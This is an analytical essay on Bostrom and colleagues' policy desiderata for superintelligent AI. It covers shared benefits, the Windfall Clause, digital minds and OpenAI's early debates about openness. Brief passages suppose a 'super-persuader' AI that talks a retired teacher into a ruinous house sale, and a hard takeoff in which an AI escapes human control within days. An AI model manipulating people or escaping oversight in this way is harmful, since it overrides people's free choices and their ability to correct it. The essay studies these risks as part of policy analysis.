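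Rost also argued that the usual checks on authority tend to fail together when the governing AI is far more capable than the people it governs. Today a court can catch what a legislature missed. If neither can understand what a superintelligence is doing, adding a second institution gives little protection. Rost was writing about an AI that governs, whereas Bostrom and colleagues left open who would do the stabilizing. The problem is smaller if human officials hold the power, but it remains if they depend on a superintelligence that their critics cannot examine.

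Elsewhere in their paper, Bostrom and colleagues warned of some of the same dangers. They noted that automated police and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or even from other elites. Under the continuity desideratum, they also advised policymakers to avoid unnecessary concentration of power, but this doesn't give the reader a way to decide how much concentration is necessary.

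Bostrom developed the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and he considered what would happen if someone drew one. He argued that protection against some such technologies could require extremely effective preventive policing and much stronger global governance.

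Suppressing knowledge sounds milder than a world government, and of these measures it bears most directly on openness. Once others have copied a published method, nobody can withdraw it, so publication largely rules out suppression and leaves only the more intrusive measures. This gives some support to keeping a few discoveries secret, but much less to secrecy about ordinary research, because the condition for suppression is that nothing milder would prevent a global catastrophe.

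### Who decides, and how fast

The process group is about how people make decisions, whatever they decide. Its first desideratum combines three qualities, each meant for a difficulty that Bostrom and colleagues expected superintelligence to create. Old assumptions might no longer hold, so decision-makers would need to reason from first principles or draw on unusually wide experience. They might face deep disputes about philosophy, strategy or religion, which would require wisdom. They would also need to understand the invention at the centre of events.

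By "wisdom" the authors meant being dependably right, or nearly right, about what matters most. This includes enough humility to abandon a plan that turns out to be a terrible mistake. They thought a leader who could not follow a technical argument would be at a disadvantage even with good advisers. If two experts disagree about whether a system is safe to launch, such a leader can compare their credentials but can't evaluate their arguments.

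These qualities are attractive in anyone with power, but they do not settle who should have it. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of assuming that knowing more gives a person the right to rule. Bostrom and colleagues did not make that claim, and they allowed the decision-maker to be an individual or a group, centralised or distributed. A company founder could still read the desideratum as a description of himself. Bostrom had warned in the openness paper that most groups probably consider themselves exceptionally careful, and it is likely that most also consider themselves exceptionally wise.

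The next desideratum is speed and decisiveness, which follows from the pace of events. Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be desirable to change constitutions quickly, and to decide and impose global arrangements much faster than countries normally negotiate and ratify treaties. A system able to do this could also make a very large mistake before anybody had time to object.

The paper therefore includes an alternative, "a capacity to moderate the pace of developments", so that slower institutions can keep up. If a new kind of AI appears every three months and an international body takes a year to assess one, the body could keep up if it worked four times faster or if new kinds appeared only once a year. Slowing down leaves more time for debate, but it delays the benefits and requires some way to stop a developer that refuses to slow down.

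In 2026, calls to pace AI development mostly take this second route. Rost reported in April that more than 133,000 people had signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for international action to prevent uncontrolled development of superintelligence, and that the House of Lords had debated a moratorium. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

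Amodei's second and third proposals closely match the desideratum because they would give companies and countries a way to slow down together. The evaluators would serve the separate desideratum of technical understanding by letting outsiders learn how the systems work. But the first desideratum requires a capacity to slow down, and in September both companies had committed only to evaluators. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer showed that a company can stop some of its own work, which is much easier than slowing its rivals. At the end of September, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that the US president had rejected restraint, so one of the governments best placed to enforce a slower pace was unwilling to do so.

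### Consent, participation and openness

Adaptability, the last of the twelve desiderata, addresses the possibility that AI will undermine principles people now take for granted. Consent is the clearest example. The law lets people give away their property or accept a dangerous job if they agree freely. Bostrom and colleagues imagined a "super-persuader", an AI that could use argument and rhetoric to persuade almost anyone of almost anything.

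Suppose a super-persuader convinces a retired teacher to sell her house for a tenth of its value. It makes no threats and tells no lies, and she is pleased with the sale. Under present rules, her consent would go a long way towards making the sale acceptable. The paper argues that it should no longer do so, because the super-persuader could have convinced almost anyone to sign. It suggests protections like those for children and adults with cognitive impairments. Her consent might be valid only if she had access to a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian had approved the sale.

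This moves some of the problem to the adviser. The teacher would need one that was loyal to her and could understand the super-persuader's methods, and whoever supplied advisers to millions of people would have great influence over them. Countries would face the same problem. A vote to accept a singleton would normally be strong evidence of its legitimacy, but weak evidence if the proposed rulers had a super-persuader and the voters did not.

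Political participation raises similar questions. It can bring more information into a decision, make sure that different interests count, and be valuable in itself. A superintelligence might gather the information better than an electorate and predict what people want without asking them. The authors said participation might keep its intrinsic value, or people might come to find it quaint and perverse if it only made results worse for everyone. They offered both examples as illustrations and did not claim that consent or voting would become obsolete.

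Rost's account of democratic legitimacy includes a theory that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. This suggests that prediction would leave out that recognition. An AI might weigh every citizen's interests perfectly, but if the citizens could not check this, they would have to take it on trust.

Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, argue more generally that work on AI governance can neglect procedure, and legitimacy in particular, when it focuses on good and bad outcomes. Bostrom and colleagues include a group of desiderata about process, but these concern competence, speed and flexibility. None of their twelve desiderata requires legitimacy or accountability, which they mention as principles that AI might undermine.

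The vector field method partly explains this omission. The authors listed only aims that superintelligence makes more important than usual. They said that a good policy should also respect many ordinary considerations, and that some existing norms might need more protection than they have now. But they also believed that AI makes it easier to rule without public support. If so, accountability should become more important than usual too, and their own method gave them good reason to include it as a thirteenth desideratum.

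In a footnote to the same discussion, Bostrom and colleagues applied adaptability to other norms. A life sentence might be just when a prisoner has thirty years left to live but unjust when medicine can extend life almost indefinitely. They also wrote that although scientists usually prize curiosity, openness and intellectual achievement, AI researchers may need to consider how others could apply their findings and what the strategic effects would be. A reviewer might then consider whether a paper would help a reckless developer catch up, as well as whether it is original and accurate.

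This is a modest claim about openness. It adds considerations to the existing criteria without asserting that the new ones should usually outweigh the old ones. A laboratory that cited the footnote to justify keeping a result secret would still have to explain what harm publication would do. The footnote is in the part of the paper that changed most between versions, so it may date from 2018.

### How readers judged the paper

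The LessWrong reader spent six to eight hours on the summary and had a mostly favourable view of the paper. The reader praised the recommendations, which "felt so reasonable and simple" and involved no large leaps of inference, but found the paper's goal hard to make out. Bostrom and colleagues said repeatedly that their list was incomplete, but did not indicate whether they had found most of the important desiderata or only a few, or why an incomplete list was useful at that stage.

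The reader guessed that Bostrom was starting a policy group under Dafoe and had simply written down the policy implications of *Superintelligence* as a starting point. The Future of Humanity Institute's review of 2016 gives this some support. Dafoe and Flynn's research group already had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers, and the institute was recruiting an international relations specialist from a leading American university. A broad list of aims would have been useful to a new group that had not yet chosen its projects.

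Conditional stabilization troubled the reader most. Global surveillance seemed terrible on its face, and the reader wondered whether it was premature to go straight to it when there were probably more finely graded options. Researchers at the institute had begun to look for such options in 2016, in a project on surveillance and "structured transparency", which is meant to let an inspector learn one necessary fact without seeing everything else. For example, a monitor might confirm, without reading customers' files, that a data centre is not training a forbidden system.

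The same reader thought that the allocation and process desiderata would apply to any technological revolution, including the industrial one. This is a reasonable criticism of a paper about what makes superintelligence special. The need for capable officials and flexible laws is familiar, and much of the argument depends on AI making it unusually urgent. The super-persuader and digital minds examples are more specific to AI.

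Several years later, Rost considered the paper the closest earlier work to his own, but noted that it neither gives necessary conditions for acceptable governance nor classifies the ways governance can fail. He therefore set six conditions, including accountability and the ability to correct or shut down the governing AI, and treated failure on any one of them as enough to reject a proposal. This standard is demanding, and he acknowledged that existing central banks and courts do not fully meet it, but it does allow some proposals to be clearly rejected.

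Bostrom and colleagues had already acknowledged that the desiderata were abstract. They left concrete policies to later research because the best policy would depend on who was carrying it out. A developer can therefore use the paper to support quite different decisions, citing expeditious progress to launch a powerful model early or AI safety to withhold it. To judge either decision, an outsider would need to know how the developer had weighed the other desiderata.

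## The policy desiderata paper: shared benefits and digital minds

Five of the twelve desiderata are about who benefits from superintelligence and which new beings people should create. Bostrom and colleagues considered only whether a transition to superintelligence gives people, whatever their politics, stronger reasons to share than they have now. They did not expect to settle old disputes about wealth and power in a short section.

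### Four reasons to share

The paper's best-known example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If somebody builds a system that might destroy humanity, she bears the risk along with the engineers and investors, but nobody asks her permission and she earns nothing. Bostrom and colleagues argued that fairness entitles her to a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. This argument supports the desideratum of universal benefit, which holds that everyone who is alive at the transition, or who could be harmed by it, should get some share of the benefits.

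The transition might also change how wealth and power are distributed. Bostrom and colleagues distinguished concentration, where fewer people hold more, from permutation, where different people hold the most. If a village's only landowner also buys all the houses, wealth becomes more concentrated. If he goes bankrupt and one of his labourers gets the land, the village is as unequal as before, but the two men have changed places.

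The policy desiderata paper claimed only that extreme versions of either change were more likely than in ordinary times, not that either change was likely. The first developer might gain a decisive advantage, and rapid change could ruin some businesses while rewarding lucky bets. Investors could not fully protect themselves by diversifying, because many start-ups do not sell shares to the public and a new kind of asset may gain most of its value before anyone notices it.

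Nobody yet knows who will win, so people have a reason to agree in advance to share. Bostrom and colleagues compared this to the veil of ignorance, John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% chance of winning $100 trillion. If they agree that the winner will divide $20 trillion equally among all ten, each country is sure of $2 trillion and still has a 10% chance of another $80 trillion. Each country's average winnings are $10 trillion with or without the agreement, but the agreement removes the risk of getting nothing.

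They thought the same was true of power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. But this argument depends on countries not knowing who will win, and that ignorance does not last. A country that expects to win has less reason to sign such an agreement, so it is easiest to reach early.

Reshuffling and ignorance together support continuity, which would let people rely on such bargains later and would limit permutation as well as concentration.

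The remaining reason to share is that superintelligence could make the world extremely rich. Epsilon-magnanimity is based on this reason and is named after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small positive quantity.

### The income calculation

To show how cheap generosity could become, Bostrom and colleagues imagined giving every human a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year. For 7.6 billion people, the population in 2018, this would cost

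7.6 billion × $40,000 = $304 trillion

a year, nearly four times the world's entire output in 2017. If $304 trillion is to be only 5% of output, the economy must produce

$304 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $6.08 quadrillion

That is about 75 times world output in 2017 at market exchange rates ($81 trillion), or about 50 times the 2017 figure adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries ($128 trillion). Reaching it would take about six doublings, since six doublings multiply an economy by 64.

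Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about 210 years. The calculation is therefore relevant to people alive now only if AI speeds up growth enormously. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month once computers can run emulations of human brains. The calculation also covers only the income in the paper's example, which includes futuristic healthcare and entertainment as well.

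The online summary *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* suggests that 0.00001% of output might pay for the same income. This would require an economy about 38 million times as large as in 2017, a much more extreme scenario than the paper's.

In a world this rich, whether the winner shares at all can matter more than how much it shares. Suppose one government controls an economy of $100 quadrillion. If it is certain to give away 0.5%, everyone gets about $66,000 a year. If instead it is equally likely to give away 10%, about $1.3 million each, or nothing, the average gift is ten times as large. Most people would still prefer the certain $66,000, because $1.3 million a year would not improve their lives twenty times as much. In an economy the size of 2017's, the certain gift would be only $53 each and the 10% gift about $1,070, so the gamble would look much better.

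Bostrom and colleagues applied this reasoning to animals too. A planner who cares a little about animal welfare might allow factory farming in a poor country to keep meat cheap. As the country gets richer, even slight concern eventually becomes enough to end the practice, whereas a planner who does not care about animals at all would never have this reason to end it.

This works only for values that need resources and have few opponents. A group that wants to build a cathedral can do so without taking much from anyone else. But abundance alone cannot satisfy a group that wants to forbid its neighbours' religion, and it cannot make everyone richer than their neighbours.

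### Whether risk creates a claim to benefit

Bostrom and colleagues generalized the Azerbaijan example into a Risk Compensation Principle. Under this principle, policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself, particularly when nobody could compensate them after the harm. Ordinary liability law lets a victim or her family sue, but human extinction would leave nobody to compensate and no courts to hear the case.

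The principle does not settle how much the girl should get. If she has 60 years left to live and the launch of a superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing her at once, the risk shortens her life by an average of three years. Since she can receive the benefits only if she survives, they would have to be worth about 3.2 years of life to her to make up for the risk. The argument therefore supports a stronger requirement than the desideratum's final wording, "some share of the benefit", which a payment of $10 a year would satisfy even though it would hardly make up for the risk.

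A developer might reply that the villager will benefit from better medicine anyway, but that depends on the medicine reaching her village. The paper gave the reply some support in a footnote, warning that charging innovators for the risks they create, without crediting them for the benefits they spread, could discourage valuable research.

Compensation also does not replace consent, just as a surgeon who operates on a patient without asking cannot make it right by paying her. One commenter on an online version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a later paper by Bostrom, said that most people do not want superintelligence and do not consent to the risks. Universal benefit does not answer that objection. It is more convincing as a rule for treating people fairly if someone builds superintelligence than as a justification for building it.

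People might have a claim on other grounds. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that sharing profits would recognise the human work and creativity behind AI, because generative models are used to make money from material that people produced over centuries. On this view, a novelist would have a stronger claim than a child who has written nothing. Both have an equal claim under the argument from risk, so that argument better supports a universal payment.

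### The Windfall Clause

Members of the Oxford governance programme soon proposed a way for companies to commit to sharing. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn, Dafoe and colleagues (2019) suggested that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits, and make that promise before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. They cited the desiderata paper and gave a similar reason for sharing, that humanity at large would have borne the risk.

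The proposed donation works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher bands of profit. The bands are defined as shares of world output, so the commitment grows only if the company becomes large relative to the world economy. In the proposal's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Donation |
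|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, almost 10% of its profit. Divided among 7.6 billion people, that is about $64 each a year, far short of $40,000. To fund the full income in an economy of $6.08 quadrillion, a single company would need a profit of about $1 quadrillion, or 16% of world output.

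The promise has a low expected cost because few companies would ever have to pay. Assuming a 1% chance of such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put that cost at about $649 million in today's money, around 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They thought this would help make the clause lawful in the United States, where courts judge a company's decision by what its directors could expect at the time. For example, the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005 later earned him more than $5.3 billion, but they were reasonable pay when granted because nobody knew what they would be worth.

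The expected cost of signing rises sharply once a company becomes likely to win, which limits what the clause can do. The same is true for a country as the veil of ignorance thins. A company that signed early might later exploit loopholes or refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues thought careful drafting could reduce the loopholes, but that the clause alone probably could not stop a company from refusing to pay.

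Governments could instead tax the profits, which O'Keefe and colleagues accepted might be better overall. But the clause needs only a company's agreement, and the money it raises can cross borders more easily than most tax revenue. A US tax on a US company would do little for a girl in Azerbaijan unless Congress chose to spend some of the revenue abroad.

The published paper lists an OpenAI email address for its first author, Cullen O'Keefe. This personally links him to both the Oxford programme and OpenAI, but it is not evidence that the company adopted the proposal.

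### Shared ownership and existing wealth

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) within rules set by a government, and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. The host government would also promise not to seize the companies. In a preamble to the online version, Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo" and said he was putting it forward so that others could compare it with alternatives, not out of great conviction.

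He expected existing property law to be more reliable than an institution designed specially for AGI. Shared ownership could also give rival countries less reason to race, because each would profit from another's success. Cross-holdings serve the same purpose in the openness paper.

Bostrom compared his model with a nationalised American project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimated that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, would score about 0.96, so open investment is more equal by this measure.

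The comparison is weak evidence about universal benefit, though. The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole population, and someone who owns no shares gets no direct return under either model. Bostrom acknowledged that people in poor countries would have very little influence. He suggested that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them, and that taxes on the companies could pay for public services. The benefits to the girl in Azerbaijan would then depend on whether one of these institutions acted for her.

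Investors would also keep the advantages they have now. In *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique*, a summary of the debate, the researcher Wei Dai objected that the model would reward company founders and early investors for increasing existential risk. Bostrom replied that society should be reluctant to confiscate the gains of people who followed the existing rules. He was open to higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as the total rate did not approach 100%.

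His reply is reasonable against a retroactive penalty, but a tax announced before the profits arrive is not retroactive. The Risk Compensation Principle also gives a reason for such a tax, since it would make the people who profit from a dangerous project compensate those they put at risk.

The same dispute affects continuity, which could seem to protect whoever is rich today, including people whose families stole their land. Bostrom and colleagues gave several reasons to want continuity. One was that a person expects to lose out without it, which might persuade a landowner from such a family but does not make his ownership just.

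A footnote in the paper considers a reshuffle in which everyone's position goes into an urn and each person draws one. Suppose nine people have $1,000 each and a tenth has $91,000. Before the draw, each person can expect $10,000 on average, so in expectation the poor gain at the rich person's expense. But afterwards nine people still have $1,000 each and one has $91,000. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that people who want redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want to reduce the gap, which the draw leaves unchanged.

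This is a good reason to prefer redistribution to a lottery, but it doesn't justify present holdings. The continuity desideratum counts only against unnecessary changes, and universal benefit would require a large transfer of wealth. Someone who thinks the current distribution is unjust can accept both desiderata if correcting the injustice counts as necessary.

### Benefits without control

A developer could give everyone a generous income while keeping all the power. Bostrom and colleagues noted that a future could be epsilon-magnanimous either because many actors with different values each had some influence, or because one extremely powerful actor happened to be generous. In the second case, people would have no protection if that actor changed its mind.

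Open investment does not guarantee shared control either. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares with equal rights to profits but 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company issued 900 shares of the first class, 99 of the second and one of the third, the owner of that one share would get 0.1% of the profits and about 35% of the votes. Bostrom wanted both profits and votes to be widely spread, but a company could use the same structure to spread the profits while concentrating the votes.

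Whether any promise is kept depends on who can enforce it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a possible future in which the first project to build superintelligence could quickly automate the economy, raise its own army and disarm every other country. It would then decide whether to give any power back. A court could hardly make such a project honour a windfall clause or a shareholder vote. Bostrom hoped that the company and its host government would restrain each other because a major step would need the support of both, but this works only while neither can ignore the other.

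Payments can therefore reach everyone without shared control, but they are not secure, so the power-sharing part of continuity matters more than its cautious wording suggests. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, also by Forethought, tentatively favours an international project as the best feasible option, while Bostrom thought a joint project would be slow to set up and hard to protect from spies.

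Bostrom also became more cautious about relying on generosity. In 2025 he calculated that one slightly generous investor who ended up with 1,000 galaxies could give every living person ten solar systems by donating 0.1% of them. But he warned that other beings might have claims to those galaxies, that generous people might change after such a transformation, and that the prospect might seem too unreal to stop a frightened government from racing. These doubts apply equally to epsilon-magnanimity in the earlier paper.

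### Digital minds that may suffer

The population desiderata concern minds that exist as software. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for computations that are wrong regardless of their effect on the outside world. A program that contained a conscious being in constant pain would be an example.

Bostrom and colleagues gave four reasons why people might commit such wrongs without noticing. Lawmakers are not used to considering the welfare of software, and the idea may seem silly to them, just as early laws against animal cruelty seemed silly to many people. A digital mind may have no face or voice to show distress with. It may also be unclear what harms it, because a mind with a different design could experience the same treatment differently. Finally, copies may be so easy to make that a small mistake affects a huge number of minds. If a million copies run at 100 times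 human speed, they have about 270,000 years of experience in a single day.

Developers might create such minds by accident. While training an AI, they often produce many versions of it and set them against each other. Bostrom and colleagues thought it quite unclear how sophisticated these versions could become before some were sentient, or before people could no longer be confident that none were.

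The paper offered no test for sentience. A developer could harm many minds while waiting for proof, but it could hardly train anything if it treated every program as a possible victim. The paper also suggested that some freedoms might need limits, even freedom of thought, because a powerful AI could commit mind crime by imagining a suffering person in enough detail to create that person inside its own mind.

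### Copies, children and votes

Many rich countries let people have as many children as they like, and support the children if the parents cannot. This system would soon collapse if parents could copy themselves. If a digital mind made one copy a day, and every copy did the same, there would be more than a billion of them after 30 days.

Society could restrict the creation of new minds or accept the risk of the vast, overworked population that Bostrom had described in the openness paper. Bostrom and colleagues preferred restrictions. Someone who wanted to create a mind might first have to set aside enough money to give it a decent life. A growing economy could also let people create some minds without setting money aside, as long as the population did not grow faster than the economy.

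Copying would cause trouble for democracy even if every copy were happy and well paid. Suppose a town has 1,000 human voters and gives the vote to 100 digital minds. If each of those makes ten copies, there are 1,100 digital voters, enough to outvote the humans. The copies may all vote the same way. Bostrom and colleagues saw three options, each with a serious cost:

- deny equal votes to some persons, including digital minds that think and feel just as humans do;
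- limit the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote;
- let people buy political power by paying for copies, at the expense of anyone who cannot or will not do so.

In a footnote, they described a version of the first option in which a voter who creates a new person must share their vote with that person. In the town, eleven minds would share each original digital vote, so the digital population would still have 100 votes and nobody would gain influence by making copies.

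The rule would also apply to biological children born after it took effect. A couple with one child would split two votes among three people, leaving each with two-thirds of a vote. In a family with five children, each person would have two-sevenths. Many people would find it unfair for a citizen's vote to depend on how many siblings they have. It is also unclear how the rule would treat a mind that a company designed from scratch, because a company has no vote to share.

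Another proposal, from Hanson, would give faster minds more votes. This would stop people from gaining power by running many slow, cheap copies, but it would favour minds rich enough to run on fast computers. Limiting who can create voters may be the least bad option because it keeps votes equal, but it gives great power to whoever issues the permits.

### Later work on digital minds

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers minds that might have stronger claims to resources and influence than any human. These include "super-beneficiaries", which would be much better than humans at turning resources into well-being. For example, the money one person spends on a holiday might give such a mind what it experiences as a century of happiness. A policy of maximising total well-being would then give nearly everything to digital minds.

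*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the original paper confuses two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. One mind might gain far more from each dollar than a person does, or a great many minds might each gain about as much as a person. The difference matters for policy because limits on copying could keep a large population from overwhelming everyone else, but would not reduce the claim of a single mind with an enormous capacity for happiness.

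Digital minds would also raise the cost of the income about a thousandfold if 7.6 trillion of them were entitled to the same amount per head as 7.6 billion humans. Universal benefit avoids some of this cost because it covers those who are alive at the transition or could be harmed by it, so it may exclude minds created later. But excluding them would be hard to defend if they were conscious and their creators had left them poor. If digital minds held most of the power, humans might themselves depend on epsilon-magnanimity.

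In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) set out a wider list of claims about how humans and digital minds might live together. They argued that simply applying human norms to beings with such different natures would not always be right. In *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a critic still found parts of the list too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if the list were a declaration of human rights adapted without rethinking what a person is. Someone, apparently Bostrom or Shulman, replied in the discussion of that comment that the list was the wreckage of an abandoned book project and was not written for technology executives or policymakers.

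Bostrom's investment paper identifies a more practical obstacle. He imagines a listed company having to explain to its shareholders that it gave up billions of dollars in profit because it sees a 40% chance that its models are conscious or otherwise have moral status. A private company whose investors share its values could more easily make that sacrifice. Opening ownership to the whole world might therefore spread the benefits more widely among humans but make it harder for a company to protect digital minds.

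## OpenAI's founding promise, the emails of January 2016 and the lawsuit

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders promised to share their research and to spread the benefits of AI widely. A company can keep either promise without the other. For example, it could give away its profits while keeping its methods secret. Within a month, Musk and another founder had agreed by email that OpenAI would share less as it got closer to building advanced AI. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its original mission.

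### The launch statement and the certificate

In its launch statement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole. It said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". This wording did not require publication, and because papers and code were alternatives, a researcher could follow it by publishing a paper and keeping the code private.

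OpenAI was firmer about patents, writing that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". But it didn't promise to apply for any, and a laboratory can keep an invention secret instead of patenting it. The statement doesn't mention data or the weights of trained models, and it doesn't specify how soon or for how long OpenAI would publish.

OpenAI also wrote that it believed AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The statement leaves open whether people would receive the technology itself or only its benefits.

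The certificate of incorporation, signed three days earlier, is more cautious. OpenAI later attached it to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general. Under the certificate, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This wording only requires the corporation to try, and the clause doesn't define when open-sourcing is applicable. If OpenAI believed that releasing a system would help terrorists, it could argue that the release would not benefit the public and that the clause did not require it.

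The certificate's terms on money have no such qualifiers. The corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. The founders therefore made a much firmer commitment on who could profit from OpenAI's work than on whether it would publish its code.

The attorney general received the registration form in August 2017. In it, OpenAI wrote that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". Bostrom had considered plans and capabilities separately from science and code, so this statement widened what OpenAI hoped, but did not promise, to share.

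### Plans and drafts before the launch

The founders had discussed limits on sharing before OpenAI existed. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world, with five people deciding how to do so when it was not obvious. He also proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk answered, "Agree on all". Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

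On 20 November, three weeks before the launch, Altman went further and told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Musk replied about the company's structure and did not object to the rule. Neither the launch statement nor any heading in the bylaws that OpenAI filed in California mentions it.

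The wording of the public promise also became weaker in the last few days before publication. In Musk's draft of 8 December, OpenAI's philosophy was "to disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible", and Altman's revision an hour later kept most of that phrase. In the published version, OpenAI wrote only that AI should be widely distributed and no longer promised to disseminate anything itself. The emails do not explain the change, which may have been stylistic.

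The emails are clearer about the intended audience. Musk wrote with his draft that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, had already told him that the message mainly had to appeal to researchers. OpenAI needed to appeal to them because it paid less than its rivals. In February 2016 its standard offer to a new researcher was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, while one Google researcher it wanted to hire was earning about $765,000 a year, mostly in shares.

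The launch statement also announced $1 billion in funding commitments, but by OpenAI's later account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk had suggested the $1 billion figure because he thought the $100 million first planned would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He had offered to cover whatever others did not provide.

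### Musk's argument for spreading AI widely

Musk publicly justified openness on safety grounds. He argued that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no individual or small group could have "AI superpower". The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* reported the remark at the time, and Bostrom quoted the argument in his paper on openness. In a joint interview with Musk and Brockman, quoted in Elektor's *OpenAI*, Altman similarly argued for AI that was "made freely available to everyone" and not concentrated in a single entity.

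This argument depends on people having the technology itself, because they are supposed to use it to restrain each other. Free medicine designed by an AI would benefit a farmer, but it would not help him resist a government that used the same AI to run its army. An organisation that shared only the benefits of AI could keep a promise to help everyone without providing the protection that Musk described.

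The argument also assumes that the many systems will be about equally strong. If one system can quickly become far more capable than the rest, the others cannot hold it back, however many people own them. An early critic of OpenAI focused on this possibility.

### Scott Alexander's objection

On 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?" on his site, Slate Star Codex. Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised Alexander's argument for his colleagues. The argument assumes a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too fast for anyone to respond. It also assumes that making an AI safe adds to the difficulty of building it. If both are true and OpenAI publishes all its work, someone without scruples who has a huge amount of hardware could easily build an unsafe AI.

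Suppose that published methods let any well-equipped group build a powerful AI in a month, and that making it safe takes another five. If a careful group and a careless one start on the same day, the careless group launches five months before the careful one is ready. If AI improves slowly after that, other people have years to notice the problem, build defences or shut the system down. If it improves very quickly, in a hard takeoff, the AI may be beyond their control within days.

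Both assumptions matter. If safety took no extra time, the careful group could launch as early as the careless one, and openness would help both equally. If takeoff were slow, Musk's idea that many AIs could restrain one another would be more plausible, because no system would get far ahead before the others caught up.

In Sutskever's summary, the dangerous person also needs an enormous amount of hardware. That excludes most hobbyists and criminals and leaves mainly large companies and governments. They could also hire researchers able to discover the missing methods, so secrecy might only delay them. The objection is strongest where a group has the hardware but lacks the methods.

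Alexander's argument, as Sutskever put it, is about what a reckless person could do with published research. Bostrom's main argument against openness is related, but it holds even without such a person, because a careful developer could also lose the time it needs for safety work.

### The exchange of 2 January 2016

Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk a link to the essay on 2 January 2016. He had seen Musk, Altman and others at OpenAI praising open-source AI in interviews. He wrote that openness was no "panacea" for safety and that there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

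The surviving copies show times in different time zones, so Musk can seem to have forwarded the message before he received it. In Pacific time, Hassabis wrote at 8:12 a.m., Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman at 8:18, and Sutskever replied to his three colleagues at 9:06.

After summarising the essay, Sutskever wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

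Musk replied "Yup" at 9:11, with Altman and Brockman copied in. Less than an hour after Hassabis's email, the founders had accepted, at least in outline, that OpenAI would become less open. The published exchange contains no objection from Altman or Brockman and no answer to Hassabis.

Sutskever accepted the danger described in the essay as a reason to close later and gave recruitment as the reason to stay open for the time being. He did not dispute the essay's assumptions or estimate how likely they were. He also did not suggest how OpenAI would recognise when to change, which is the main practical difficulty with the reversible openness that Bostrom discussed.

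Hassabis had his own interests in the matter, since DeepMind was competing with OpenAI for staff. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman had told Musk that DeepMind was preparing large counter-offers to everyone who had joined. If OpenAI became less open, it would be somewhat less attractive to researchers, but DeepMind would also lose access to its discoveries. Hassabis's interests are a reason to examine his argument carefully, but they don't justify rejecting it.

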